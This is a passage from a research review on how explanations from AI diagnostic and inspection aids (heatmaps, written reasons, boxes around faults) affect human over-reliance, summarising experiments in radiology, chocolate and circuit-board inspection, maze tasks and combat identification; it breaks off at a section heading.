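Length is another possible explanation. The step-by-step texts averaged 189 words and the short answers 63. After the researchers adjusted for the length of the advice, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they took, the advantage of the step-by-step texts over the short answers shrank to 2.5 points. That adjustment may be too strict, since an explanation could help by giving radiologists a reason to spend longer on a case.

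Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians identify and correct the aid's errors. If so, radiologists who received these reasons should have overridden wrong advice more often.

| | Short answer | Step-by-step reasons | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with correct advice (of 20) | 15 | 16 | 13 |
| Followed correct advice, sound explanation | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
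| Followed correct advice, flawed explanation | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 69.4–75.0% | 69.6% | 20.0–36.7% |

For the ranked list, the table counts only the first diagnosis as the advice. The ranges in the last row cover wrong diagnoses, whether their explanations were flawed or sound.

Radiologists overrode wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasons as with the short answer. If anything, the step-by-step reasons made correct advice more persuasive, mainly when the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained errors. Radiologists accepted 94% of these diagnoses, slightly more than when the step-by-step explanation was sound. This improved their scores, but it suggests they weren't checking the reasoning.

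Radiologists did far worse with the ranked list, overriding at most 37% of its wrong first choices, even though the correct diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases. The researchers had thought that listing alternatives might stop radiologists from settling on one answer too early. They now suspect that naming five options makes the list seem complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. This can't explain why they passed over a correct diagnosis on the list. The formats were also wrong on different numbers of cases, so the list's errors may have been harder to spot.

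*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice drawn from several types of data, found a pattern closer to the step-by-step result. Written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their overall reliance on the aid improved, but the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

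### Text, heatmaps or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared text and heatmaps on a task somewhat closer to search. Eighty-five doctors and medical students, all trained to read chest X-rays but not specialist radiologists, each judged 80 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the aid named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was present. Participants therefore knew what to look for but had to find the evidence in the image.

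Everyone used four versions of the aid in random order: advice alone, advice with a heatmap, advice with text, and advice with both. The same classifier produced all the advice and was right 70% of the time, but participants believed they were using four different AI models. The text came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports.

Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They also agreed with the aid more often with text alone, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% for the other versions.

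Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, separately from whether the advice was right. This produced four combinations of right or wrong advice with a relatively accurate or inaccurate explanation. Wrong advice often comes with an inaccurate explanation, which can alert a reader to the mistake because it doesn't match the image. But an aid may also accurately describe a shadow on the lung and attribute it to the wrong disease.

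Explanations generally helped when their accuracy matched that of the advice, and hurt when it didn't. In matched cases, participants with both text and a heatmap were 6.3 points more accurate than those with advice alone, and 7.1 points more accurate than those with text alone. In mismatched cases, heatmaps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points. Users can't tell which kind of case they have, so these gains are only useful if an aid's explanations are usually inaccurate when its advice is wrong.

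The accuracy of text-only explanations influenced participants' decisions less than the accuracy of visual explanations did. When wrong advice came with a relatively accurate text, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than with no explanation. When correct advice came with a relatively inaccurate text, they did better than with an equally inaccurate heatmap, because they accepted the advice anyway. These participants had medical training, but they showed the same pattern as the lay people who judged moles.

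Participants didn't accept the text hastily. They spent an average of 42.8 seconds on an image with text, 39.6 with a heatmap and 36.0 with advice alone, although they must have spent some of the extra time reading. They also liked the text best, and estimated that the version with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the version with text, even though both gave equally accurate advice.

The researchers planned the analysis in advance, which makes the results more credible. But they made many comparisons, and several differences are significant only at the 0.05 level before correcting for the number of tests.

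### Is fluency the cause?

Several researchers think written reasons persuade people because they are fluent, meaning that the text reads smoothly and sounds confident. Xu and colleagues suggest that people have to interpret a heatmap and compare similar images carefully, whereas they can get a complete story from text with little effort. Readers may mistake following the story easily for understanding the case. Naming a feature may also change what people see. Someone who has just read "irregular border" may see an ambiguous edge as irregular.

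To explain why written reasons persuade people, Kayser and colleagues point to assertive wording and the resemblance between generated text and human speech. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that step-by-step reasoning can lead people to credit a model with superior knowledge, though it treats deference as dependent on the user and the task.

These are conjectures, because the experiments measured what people decided after reading a text but did not vary how fluent or assertive the text was. Sánchez, who reviewed the wider literature, also called the idea plausible but found no studies that tested it directly.

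Some of the results are hard to explain by fluency alone. The radiologists' step-by-step reasons and ranked lists came from the same model and had similar lengths, so they were presumably about equally fluent. Yet radiologists followed 30% of the wrong advice in one format and 63% to 80% in the other. In the chest X-ray experiment, adding a heatmap reduced over-reliance without making the text less fluent. The text that swayed lay people in the mole experiment was hardly a flowing narrative, because the researchers had told GPT-4V to list its reasons in bullet points and keep them as short as possible.

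The one-sidedness of the explanations may matter as much. GPT-4V was prompted only for reasons supporting the classifier's answer. The similar images were one-sided too, since the software chose only images with the same label as its prediction. If it misclassified a harmless mole as a melanoma, people saw three melanomas for comparison. Similar images were second to written reasons in how much they helped when the aid was right and how much they hurt when it was wrong, although their difference from a bare prediction was not significant. A heatmap, which does not favour either answer, had a smaller effect.

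The text may also have been harder to check. A reader can often see that a heatmap marks the patient's shoulder instead of the lungs, but needs some skill to tell whether a faint shadow fits a written description. This would explain why inaccurate text put people off less than inaccurate heatmaps did, and why lay people were so vulnerable to it.

Researchers could separate these causes by giving different groups the same claims about the same image, varying whether the prose is polished or clumsy and whether the wording is confident or cautious. Another group could read an equally polished text that also includes the evidence against the aid's answer. If fluency alone persuades people, this text should sway them as much as the one-sided version.

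## Does the effect appear in searches outside medicine?

Outside medicine, extra information about an aid has usually helped. Factory workers who saw heatmaps missed fewer defects and raised fewer false alarms than colleagues with an unexplained aid. People in a simulated combat task relied on an aid more appropriately when they knew how reliable it was. The clearest harm came from explanations that pointed to the wrong place.

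### Faults in chocolate bars

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) asked people to inspect photographs of chocolate moulds, each holding 81 bars. Two-thirds of the moulds contained one small fault, such as a fracture or an air bubble. Before each photograph, participants read the AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay". In half of the experiment, they also saw a red box around the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". They had five seconds to decide.

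In this task, the advice was a verdict on the whole mould, so the box was an explanation. The researchers invented the verdicts and placed the boxes by hand, which let them control each kind of mistake. The verdict was right for 80% of the moulds. For 10% of the moulds, the verdict was correctly "faulty", but the box surrounded an intact bar instead of the fault.

Each of the two experiments had 30 participants. The second is the cleaner test because it had more images, uniform lighting and only one type of fault, the fractures that people had found hardest to see. The table shows how often its participants made the wrong decision.

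| Mould and advice | Verdict alone | Verdict and box |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Faulty, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Faulty, aid says "okay" | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Intact, aid says "okay" | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Intact, aid says "faulty" | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. Over all the images, the boxes cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5% and decision time from 3.4 seconds to 2.2. Someone who always copied the verdict would have been wrong 20% of the time, so people did worse than that without the boxes and better with them. The first experiment found the same pattern with smaller effects. Its participants also inspected some moulds with no aid. They did better than this when they saw the boxes, but not when they saw the verdict alone.

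When the aid correctly classified a mould as faulty, a correctly placed box reduced errors by 31 percentage points and a misplaced one increased them by 25. At those rates, boxes would reduce missed faults on such moulds unless more than half the boxes were misplaced.

Eye tracking helps explain the harm. When the box was misplaced, participants looked at the real fault on 53.6% of the moulds, compared with 74.9% when they had only the verdict. They searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6, but decided hardly any faster because they spent time examining the box. Most of the extra errors probably came from never looking at the fault, since the share of faults they looked at fell by 21 points and their errors rose by 25. The British screening readers' eye movements, by contrast, had barely changed.

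Participants with a misplaced box had already read, correctly, that the mould was faulty. They seem to have rejected this verdict because they checked the box and found nothing wrong there. Anyone who had accepted the verdict without checking would have been right. Few participants stopped searching altogether, but many searched less.

This shortcut was no better than guessing in the experiment, because misplaced boxes and false verdicts were equally common. When the verdict was "faulty" but the bar in the box was intact, there was an even chance of a fault elsewhere. The shortcut would be safer in a factory where misplaced boxes were rare.

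On intact moulds that the aid had wrongly flagged as faulty, participants with boxes spent about half as long searching the rest of the mould as those without, and were at least as accurate. In the 2017 mammogram experiments, by contrast, boxes on clean images had greatly increased false alarms. Müller and colleagues attribute their better result to the fact that any irregularity in a chocolate bar is a fault, so people don't have to decide whether something suspicious is harmless.

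### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments that make it hard to argue that explanations generally harm decisions. Both randomly assigned professionals to an aid with or without explanations and gave the two groups the same advice.

In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had a missing, wrong or faulty component. They saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and the aid's quality score, which ranged from 0 to 100. A score below 90 suggested a defect. One group also saw a heatmap of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

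In the second, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which contained at least one. They saw a similar score, and one group also saw a heatmap.

| | Boards: score alone | Boards: score and heatmap | X-rays: score alone | X-rays: score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| False alarms on clean images | 5% | 0.4% | 32% | 23% |
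| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed correct advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, so the false-alarm rates in the table can be calculated from the other figures. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers (p = 0.001) and 4.7 points among the radiologists (p = 0.01). Neither group slowed down. The workers took about 5 seconds per board and the radiologists 10 to 11 seconds per X-ray.

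Radiologists who saw heatmaps found the same share of lesions as those who didn't, but raised about four fewer false alarms on the 43 clean X-rays. The accuracy figures in the 2024 mammogram experiment had the opposite effect.

Senoner and colleagues conclude that heatmaps helped experts both to follow correct advice and to overrule wrong advice, but only the factory workers overruled wrong advice more often with heatmaps. The radiologists overruled it slightly less often.

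Neither result for wrong advice is very precise, because each aid made only five mistakes (calculated from its accuracy). One aid missed two defective boards, the other missed two X-rays with lesions, and each wrongly flagged three clean images. The workers' improvement from 86.4% to 96.9% therefore amounts to half a board per person. It is statistically significant but depends on those five boards. The radiologists' decline amounts to a third of an X-ray and could be due to chance.

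Most of the benefit came from images on which the aid was right. With heatmaps, workers judged about ten more of these boards correctly than workers without them, and radiologists judged about four more X-rays correctly. Radiologists without heatmaps had rejected more than a quarter of the correct advice, so they made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. The result is good evidence that heatmaps can lead people to accept more of a good aid's correct advice, but weak evidence that they help people catch its mistakes.

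The heatmaps also showed people where to look, which the score alone did not. The marks on a mammogram from a detection aid already do this. Both the Siemens workers and the people inspecting chocolate may have benefited from seeing where a fault might be, whether or not they learned anything about the aid's reasoning. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this and invite sceptical readers to treat their work as "simply a cueing study". Researchers would have to compare a heatmap with a plain box around the same place to find out what the heatmap adds to a detection aid.

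### Soldiers and airport bags

The closest counterpart to the mammogram experiment on accuracy disclosure comes from research on combat identification, or telling enemies from friends. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises a Canadian military project that included experiments by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands on a rifle-mounted device. The device sends a laser query to a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. If no reply comes back, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder.

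The researchers scored participants' reliance on the aid by comparing their response threshold with the best possible one. The best threshold depends on how common enemies are and how costly each error is. If both errors cost the same and correct decisions are equally valuable, a person should fire when

(likelihood of the evidence if the target is an enemy) ÷ (likelihood if a friend) ≥ (share of friends) ÷ (share of enemies)

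Suppose that 80% of the targets that don't reply are enemies. The right-hand side is then 0.25, so a person should fire even if what they see is up to four times as likely to come from a friend as from an enemy. If only half are enemies, the person should fire only if what they see is at least as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. Someone who doesn't know how reliable the device is can't set this threshold correctly.

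Participants estimated the aid's reliability poorly on their own. Those who learned its true reliability trusted it and relied on it appropriately. This is a better outcome than in the mammogram experiment, but the experiments judged success differently, and Bryant's conclusion is about people's response threshold rather than their discrimination. By this standard, the informed mammogram readers' lower threshold could be an improvement or a mistake, depending on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

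In a later experiment in the project, participants discriminated better when a graphic faded as the aid became less reliable. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability and its identification of the target appeared together instead of separately.

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, Spain (2009) found that people searching simulated radar images raised more false alarms as the aid's stated confidence rose, much as lay searchers accepted false marks that had high confidence values.

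*The role of trust in automation reliance* reports three studies of another kind of disclosure, a general explanation of why an aid might make mistakes. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable versions unless they knew why it might err. Knowing this increased their trust and reliance even when the aid was unreliable, which helped people with a good aid but harmed those with a poor one.

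Baggage screening provides less direct evidence. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019), Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues had 30 certified screeners and 30 students look for guns and knives in X-ray images. Half of each group had an aid, which they could set to show nothing, a frame around the whole bag, or a frame around the suspicious item. Among the students, those with the aid were better at telling bags with weapons from bags without them, but among the screeners they were not.

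All the participants with the aid knew only that it might sometimes fail, so the experiment can't show the effect of disclosing its accuracy. The right disclosure could have been useful, though, because the aid never missed a weapon. All its mistakes were flags on harmless bags or frames around the wrong item. Anyone who knew this could have safely passed every bag marked "No target", more than a third of all the bags. Participants would have learned much less from being told the aid's overall accuracy, which was 75%.

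The screeners agreed with the aid more often than the students did, although they reported no more trust in it. They may not have followed it more, because experts would often agree with an aid that was usually right even if they ignored it.

### Automated advice more generally

Reviews and experiments on transparency in many kinds of automated aids don't establish a consistent benefit. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. It could still help greatly in some tasks and do harm in others.

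Recent experiments on managing uncrewed vehicles have been more favourable to transparency. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants decided whether to accept automated advice. With greater transparency, they judged the advice more accurately, decided faster and found the work less demanding. Telling people whose trust was inappropriate to slow down and check the display did not make them more accurate. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also found that transparency improved accuracy, and that letting operators choose how much transparency they wanted was no better than a fixed setting.

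These operators judged advice about a mission and could check it against information on their display. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the main danger in the chocolate task, where a misplaced box kept people from looking at the fault.

### Why mammography might be different

Heatmaps also helped the radiologists reading chest X-rays, so whether they help doesn't depend simply on whether the task is medical. The table compares the tasks on several features that could matter. Its third column gives the share of images flagged by the aid that contained a target, calculated from each experiment's design or the aid's accuracy.

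| Task | Images with a target | Flagged images with a target | Cost of a miss at work | Can a close look settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate moulds | 67% | 85% | Faulty product | Yes |
| Circuit boards | 14% | 90% | Faulty product, higher costs later | Usually, by comparison with a faultless board |
| Chest X-rays | 14% | 63% | Undetected disease | Often not |
| Cabin bags | 50% | 80% | Weapon on an aircraft | Usually, with training |
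| Mammograms, 2024 experiment | 6% | 15–19% | Undetected cancer | Usually, because the tumours were easy to recognise |

Mammography differs most from the other tasks in the third column. When most flags are right, an explanation that makes people follow them more often will usually improve their decisions. In the mammogram experiment, most flags were wrong, so anything that made people more willing to report a cancer was likely to cause false alarms.

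This gap is partly due to prevalence. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that defects and lesions were more common in their experiments than in practice, but think this had little effect on the results because both groups saw the same images. That makes the comparison fair, but the benefit could still be smaller if targets were rare. If only 1% of boards were defective and the Siemens aid kept the same error rates, about one in three of its flags would be correct, instead of nine in ten.

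The baggage experiment has a similar limitation. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners are less ready to report a threat because real threats are rare. Many airports therefore add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, which makes targets more common and gives screeners regular feedback.

Heatmaps helped the factory workers overrule wrong advice but did not help the radiologists, perhaps because the workers could check the evidence more easily. A worker could compare the highlighted component with the same part of a faultless board. A radiologist had no such reference and had to judge whether a faint shadow was a lesion. Comparing boards seems to have required little expertise, since lay people recruited online for the same task gained 6.3 points of balanced accuracy from heatmaps, almost as much as the workers. Difficulty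 checking the evidence is less likely to explain the false alarms in the mammogram experiment, where the tumours were easy to recognise.

The consequences of a miss may affect which kind of error an explanation reduces. Senoner and colleagues think the radiologists were cautious because overlooking a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. Without heatmaps, the radiologists already found 90% of the lesions but raised false alarms on a third of the clean X-rays, so they had more room to improve on false alarms. The factory workers started with more misses and fewer false alarms, and reduced both. At an airport, a false alarm has relatively minor consequences. According to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, screeners decide within seconds and send suspicious bags for a second search, usually by hand and with a test for traces of explosives.

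Time pressure explains less, because heatmaps helped radiologists who had an average of 42 seconds for each X-ray and used only about a quarter of that time. In the chocolate task, however, the five-second limit may have exaggerated the benefit of correct boxes, because people without them had little time to examine 81 bars.

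## Why can an explanation that readers value fail to improve their decisions?

An explanation can help a reader catch an aid's mistake only if it looks different when the advice is wrong and the reader can spot the difference without too much effort. Readers may like an explanation that meets neither condition. For example, a heatmap can look as convincing over harmless tissue as over a cancer.

Such an explanation can still raise a total score by leading people to follow a good aid more often. This is probably how heatmaps helped the radiologists who looked for lung lesions.

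### Telling right advice from wrong

What an explanation reveals about the advice depends on how often similar explanations accompany right and wrong answers:

odds that the advice is right, after seeing the explanation = odds before × (share of right answers with such an explanation ÷ share of wrong answers with one)

Suppose an aid is right on 80% of images, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1, and 90% of its right answers come with a convincing heatmap. If 90% of its wrong answers do too, the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the heatmap doesn't help the reader judge whether the answer is right. If only 45% of its wrong answers do, a convincing heatmap raises the odds to 8 to 1. An unconvincing one lowers them to about 0.7 to 1, so the answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

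*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. Its main example is a maze. Finding a way through can take a long search, but anyone can check a highlighted path by following it. Easy checking can make even a poor aid useful. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone, and who can always tell when an aid is right, would reach 82% with an aid that is right only 10% of the time. They would accept its correct answers and work out the rest themselves.

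To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments and ask whether people using an aid with explanations outperformed both people alone and the aid alone. They did in all five tasks where Fok and Weld class the explanations as verifiable. They did in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well with advice and confidence scores alone. The pattern is clear, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Fok and Weld devised the theory to explain these results. Most of the tasks, such as predicting incomes or answering trivia questions, were also very different from medical imaging.

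Even a maze can be only partly checked. A highlighted path that crosses a wall is clearly wrong, but there may still be another way out. Detection aids have a similar limitation. A reader can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but must search the whole of an unmarked image to confirm that it is clean. Even close inspection of a marked spot may not be enough. Radiologists send some masses for biopsy because the image alone can't show whether they are cancerous.

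### What a check costs

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) tested how the effort of checking an aid's suggestions affects reliance on them. In five online experiments, 731 people worked out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated aid suggested an exit and was usually right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

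The drawn route made people accept fewer wrong suggestions on the largest mazes, which measured 50 by 50 cells, but made no detectable difference on small and medium ones. The researchers had expected it to help on medium mazes too. They explain the result by arguing that people could solve a small maze about as easily as they could check the route, whereas on a large maze the route saved them a lot of work.

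Another group received the route in words ("left, up, right"). These participants accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people with no explanation. The words described the same path, so they could reveal a mistake, but finding it was tedious. The researchers recruited this group later, so the comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups.

In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after crossing a wall. Each of the 15 people who saw this version received three wrong suggestions and accepted none. This shows that people will reject advice when they can see it is wrong, but a real aid could hardly offer such an explanation, because software that could detect an error like this could avoid making it.

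Money mattered as well. In an experiment with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore see over-reliance as a choice that responds to costs and benefits. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that a check would reveal it × cost of accepting a mistake > cost of the check

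In the experiment on pay, about one in four suggestions was wrong, so even a perfect check was worth at most 12.5 cents per maze at the higher pay rate and 0.25 cents at the lower.

The same reasoning applies to marks on mammograms. In the 2017 red-box experiment where cancer was rare, looking carefully at a marked image was about 12 times as likely to reveal a cancer as looking carefully at an unmarked one. Radiologists should check more than the maze participants did, because a missed cancer matters far more than 50 cents, but they also have far more images to read.

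Accepting an aid's advice without checking it can be the right policy. Fok and Weld describe a person who is right 60% of the time and an aid that is right 99.999% of the time. Deferring to that aid is sensible even in the rare cases when it is wrong, but the usual measure of over-reliance would count those cases as failures.

The effort of checking has the most direct experimental support of the reasons why explanations fail, because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the difficulty, the format and the pay and observed the effect of each. It may also explain the disappointing results with medical images, which are often harder to check than a maze, but this is an inference.

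### Heatmaps that mark the right place for a wrong answer

A heatmap shows where the aid found its evidence but not whether that evidence supports the answer. If an aid mistakes a harmless lump for a cancer, the heatmap will probably centre on the lump, just as it would on a real cancer. Fok and Weld call such explanations "plausible but wrong". The heatmap may still be useful as a mark that draws the reader's eyes to something worth judging, but it doesn't help the reader judge it.

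A misplaced heatmap is more informative. If an aid diagnoses lung cancer and the heatmap highlights something outside the lung, the reader has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But the diagnosis may still be right, and a reader who distrusts it has to examine the image again without the aid's help. This fits Kayser and colleagues' finding that explanations generally helped only when the explanation and the advice were both accurate or both inaccurate.

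*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared how well seven heatmap methods and radiologists locate findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of X-rays, and a separate group of three did the same. The researchers then measured how closely the heatmaps and the second group's outlines each overlapped with the first pair's outlines.

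Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods but still did worse than the radiologists. According to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, its overlap was 24% lower on average, and 76% lower for lung lesions, in the version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2022. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places, so heatmaps were least precise for the kinds of target that people most need help finding. Heatmaps did better than the radiologists on two of the ten findings, both of which affect areas of lung tissue.

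The results for medical devices, such as tubes, show that a heatmap's position may have little to do with whether the model's answer is right. The model was excellent at recognising whether an X-ray contained a device. Given a random X-ray with a device and a random one without, it would score the first higher 97% of the time. But the hottest point of the heatmap fell on the device in only 36% of cases.

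Ridley quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the research, as saying that heatmaps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the researchers scored the heatmaps on X-rays where the model had correctly detected the finding. They did not test whether heatmaps look different when the model is wrong. They found that heatmaps were better placed when the model was more confident, which might give readers a weak clue about whether the model is right.

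### Heatmaps that don't reflect the model

A badly placed heatmap may still be faithful to the model. If a model recognises a tube from some other feature of the X-ray, a faithful heatmap should highlight that feature and miss the tube. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the heatmap method caused the bad placement.

A more direct test of faithfulness is to scramble the values a model has learned and see whether the heatmap changes. If it stays much the same, it can't have depended much on what the model learned. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) cites an evaluation with chest X-rays in which heatmap methods showed weaknesses on this test and their results were not consistently repeatable.

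These tests compared heatmaps with models or with radiologists' outlines and did not measure readers' decisions, so any harm from unfaithful heatmaps is inferred. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters less than whether it lets the reader verify the model's answer. A radiologist can confirm that a box contains a tumour without knowing how the software found it, whereas a complete list of the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would not help with that check. But an unfaithful heatmap is less likely to reveal that the software relied on something irrelevant, such as a label on the film.

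### Where readers looked

Users can also rely on an explanation instead of making the check it was supposed to encourage. The clearest evidence comes from the chocolate mould study, where eye tracking showed that people shown a misplaced box were less likely to look at the real fault. Physicians' "simple trust" in boxes on chest X-rays may be another case, but the researchers inferred from quick agreement that the physicians weren't checking.

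Explanations may also draw attention away from the image. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong cite a usability test of a chest X-ray aid in which radiologists took 14 seconds (33%) longer to report with the aid, mostly because they examined the heatmaps. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the extra time would be harmful only if it left less time for something more useful. Overload or the content of the explanations might explain why more detail led to worse decisions in the breast cancer study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed.

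*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite of displacement, using an explanation designed to send readers back to the image. In the experiment, 56 medical students and doctors judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. An aid gave an answer for each X-ray, which was right for 18 and wrong for 6. Half the participants could open a card that told them where to look and which signs to look for, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. The card had no heatmap or confidence value.

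| When the advice was wrong | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze switches between advice and X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The card clearly affected where people looked. When the advice was wrong, people with the card moved their eyes between the advice and the X-ray 41% more often than people without it, and spent 20% longer looking at the X-ray. They also took longer overall, so the share of their time spent on the X-ray hardly changed. When the advice was right, the card had a smaller effect on both eye movements and time spent on the X-ray.

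The effect on decisions was much less certain. The difference in rejections was about 9 out of 168 decisions (95 compared with 86), and Han and colleagues don't treat it as evidence of better diagnosis. Even with the card available, participants accepted more than 40% of the wrong advice, when choosing at random would have led them to accept about 50%.

One reason may be that participants seldom used the card. Based on the published percentages, they opened it, zoomed in on the image, or did both on only about 38% of the X-rays with wrong advice, so the card stayed closed for most of the aid's mistakes.

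The group with the card also had more students (15 of 28, compared with 11 of 28 in the group without it), and less experienced readers might look back and forth more anyway. Han and colleagues point out that frequent switching can be a sign of uncertainty as well as of checking. The same six X-rays always came with wrong advice, so something about those images could explain why the card had more effect on them.

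### Physicians who recognised bad advice without studying the reasons

People can also catch mistakes without paying much attention to the explanation. Two papers describe a simulation in which 38 intensive care physicians treated a mannequin for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an aid's recommended doses with four explanations and could change their prescriptions. Each physician received six recommendations, of which four were safe and two were dangerously high or low.

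Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the gaze of the 19 physicians with usable recordings. The physicians' eyes paused on the aid's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra pauses were on the recommendation itself. Pauses on each explanation averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real increase.

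In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations from being carried out automatically, compared with 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes physicians who only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The physicians in the study did not look at the patient's chart or monitor any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

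The physicians probably recognised the danger from the doses, because they had just chosen their own and could see that the aid's were extreme. Wrong advice on a mammogram usually isn't visible in this way, because a box looks the same around harmless tissue as around a cancer. The explanations may also have helped, but every physician saw them, so we can't tell from this experiment what would have happened without them.

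### Liking an explanation and deciding better with it

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about aids for reading chest X-rays. Both groups considered heatmaps and confidence values essential. One radiologist said that seeing where the aid was suspicious "helps boost my confidence", but greater confidence helps only when the aid is right. Others warned against cluttered screens and wanted to turn the heatmap on and off. The interviews show what experienced users want, but they did not measure decisions, and the participants had different aids in mind.

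In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026), ten radiologists used a simulated aid to judge how far lung cancer had spread. Each assessed three patients, one with a heatmap, one with a plot of features the aid had supposedly learned, and one with a decision tree. The radiologists said they would be more likely to adopt the aid with any of these explanations than one that gave no reasons.

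Yet radiologists changed only one of about 30 assessments after seeing the explanation. The researchers had deliberately altered one of the aid's recommendations for each radiologist, but they did not report whether the explanations made final assessments more accurate. The ratings are also weak evidence of usefulness, because the statistical test compared them with the lowest point on the scale, so anything above "not useful" counted in favour of the explanations. All ten participants were also co-authors of the paper.

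When an explanation revealed a flaw in the aid's reasoning, the radiologists often criticised the explanation, sometimes blaming it for the aid's mistakes. Yet revealing flaws is one of the main things an explanation should do. The plots of learned features exposed an oversimplified rule about distance from the main tumour, and were the least popular format. They were also hard to read, so their low ranking may have been partly deserved. Still, a developer who chose explanations by popularity could remove the ones that best expose errors.

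Other measures of preference also did not match behaviour. The intensive care physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they looked at it. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, people liked written reasons best but were more accurate with heatmaps when the advice was wrong.

People sometimes do prefer the explanations that help them. In the last maze experiment, 76 people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes, the same conditions in which explanations had reduced over-reliance. But maze participants practised with immediate feedback on their answers, so they could learn which explanations helped. Radiologists may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and may not hear about a cancer they missed until years later, if at all.

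## How should an aid present its advice and reasons?

Experiments give the most support to changing when marks appear and what users read about them. Support is weaker for showing opposing arguments and comparison cases, which might help users question a mark. Most of the evidence on timing and wording comes from lay people in laboratories, and every option has a drawback.

### Searching before the marks appear

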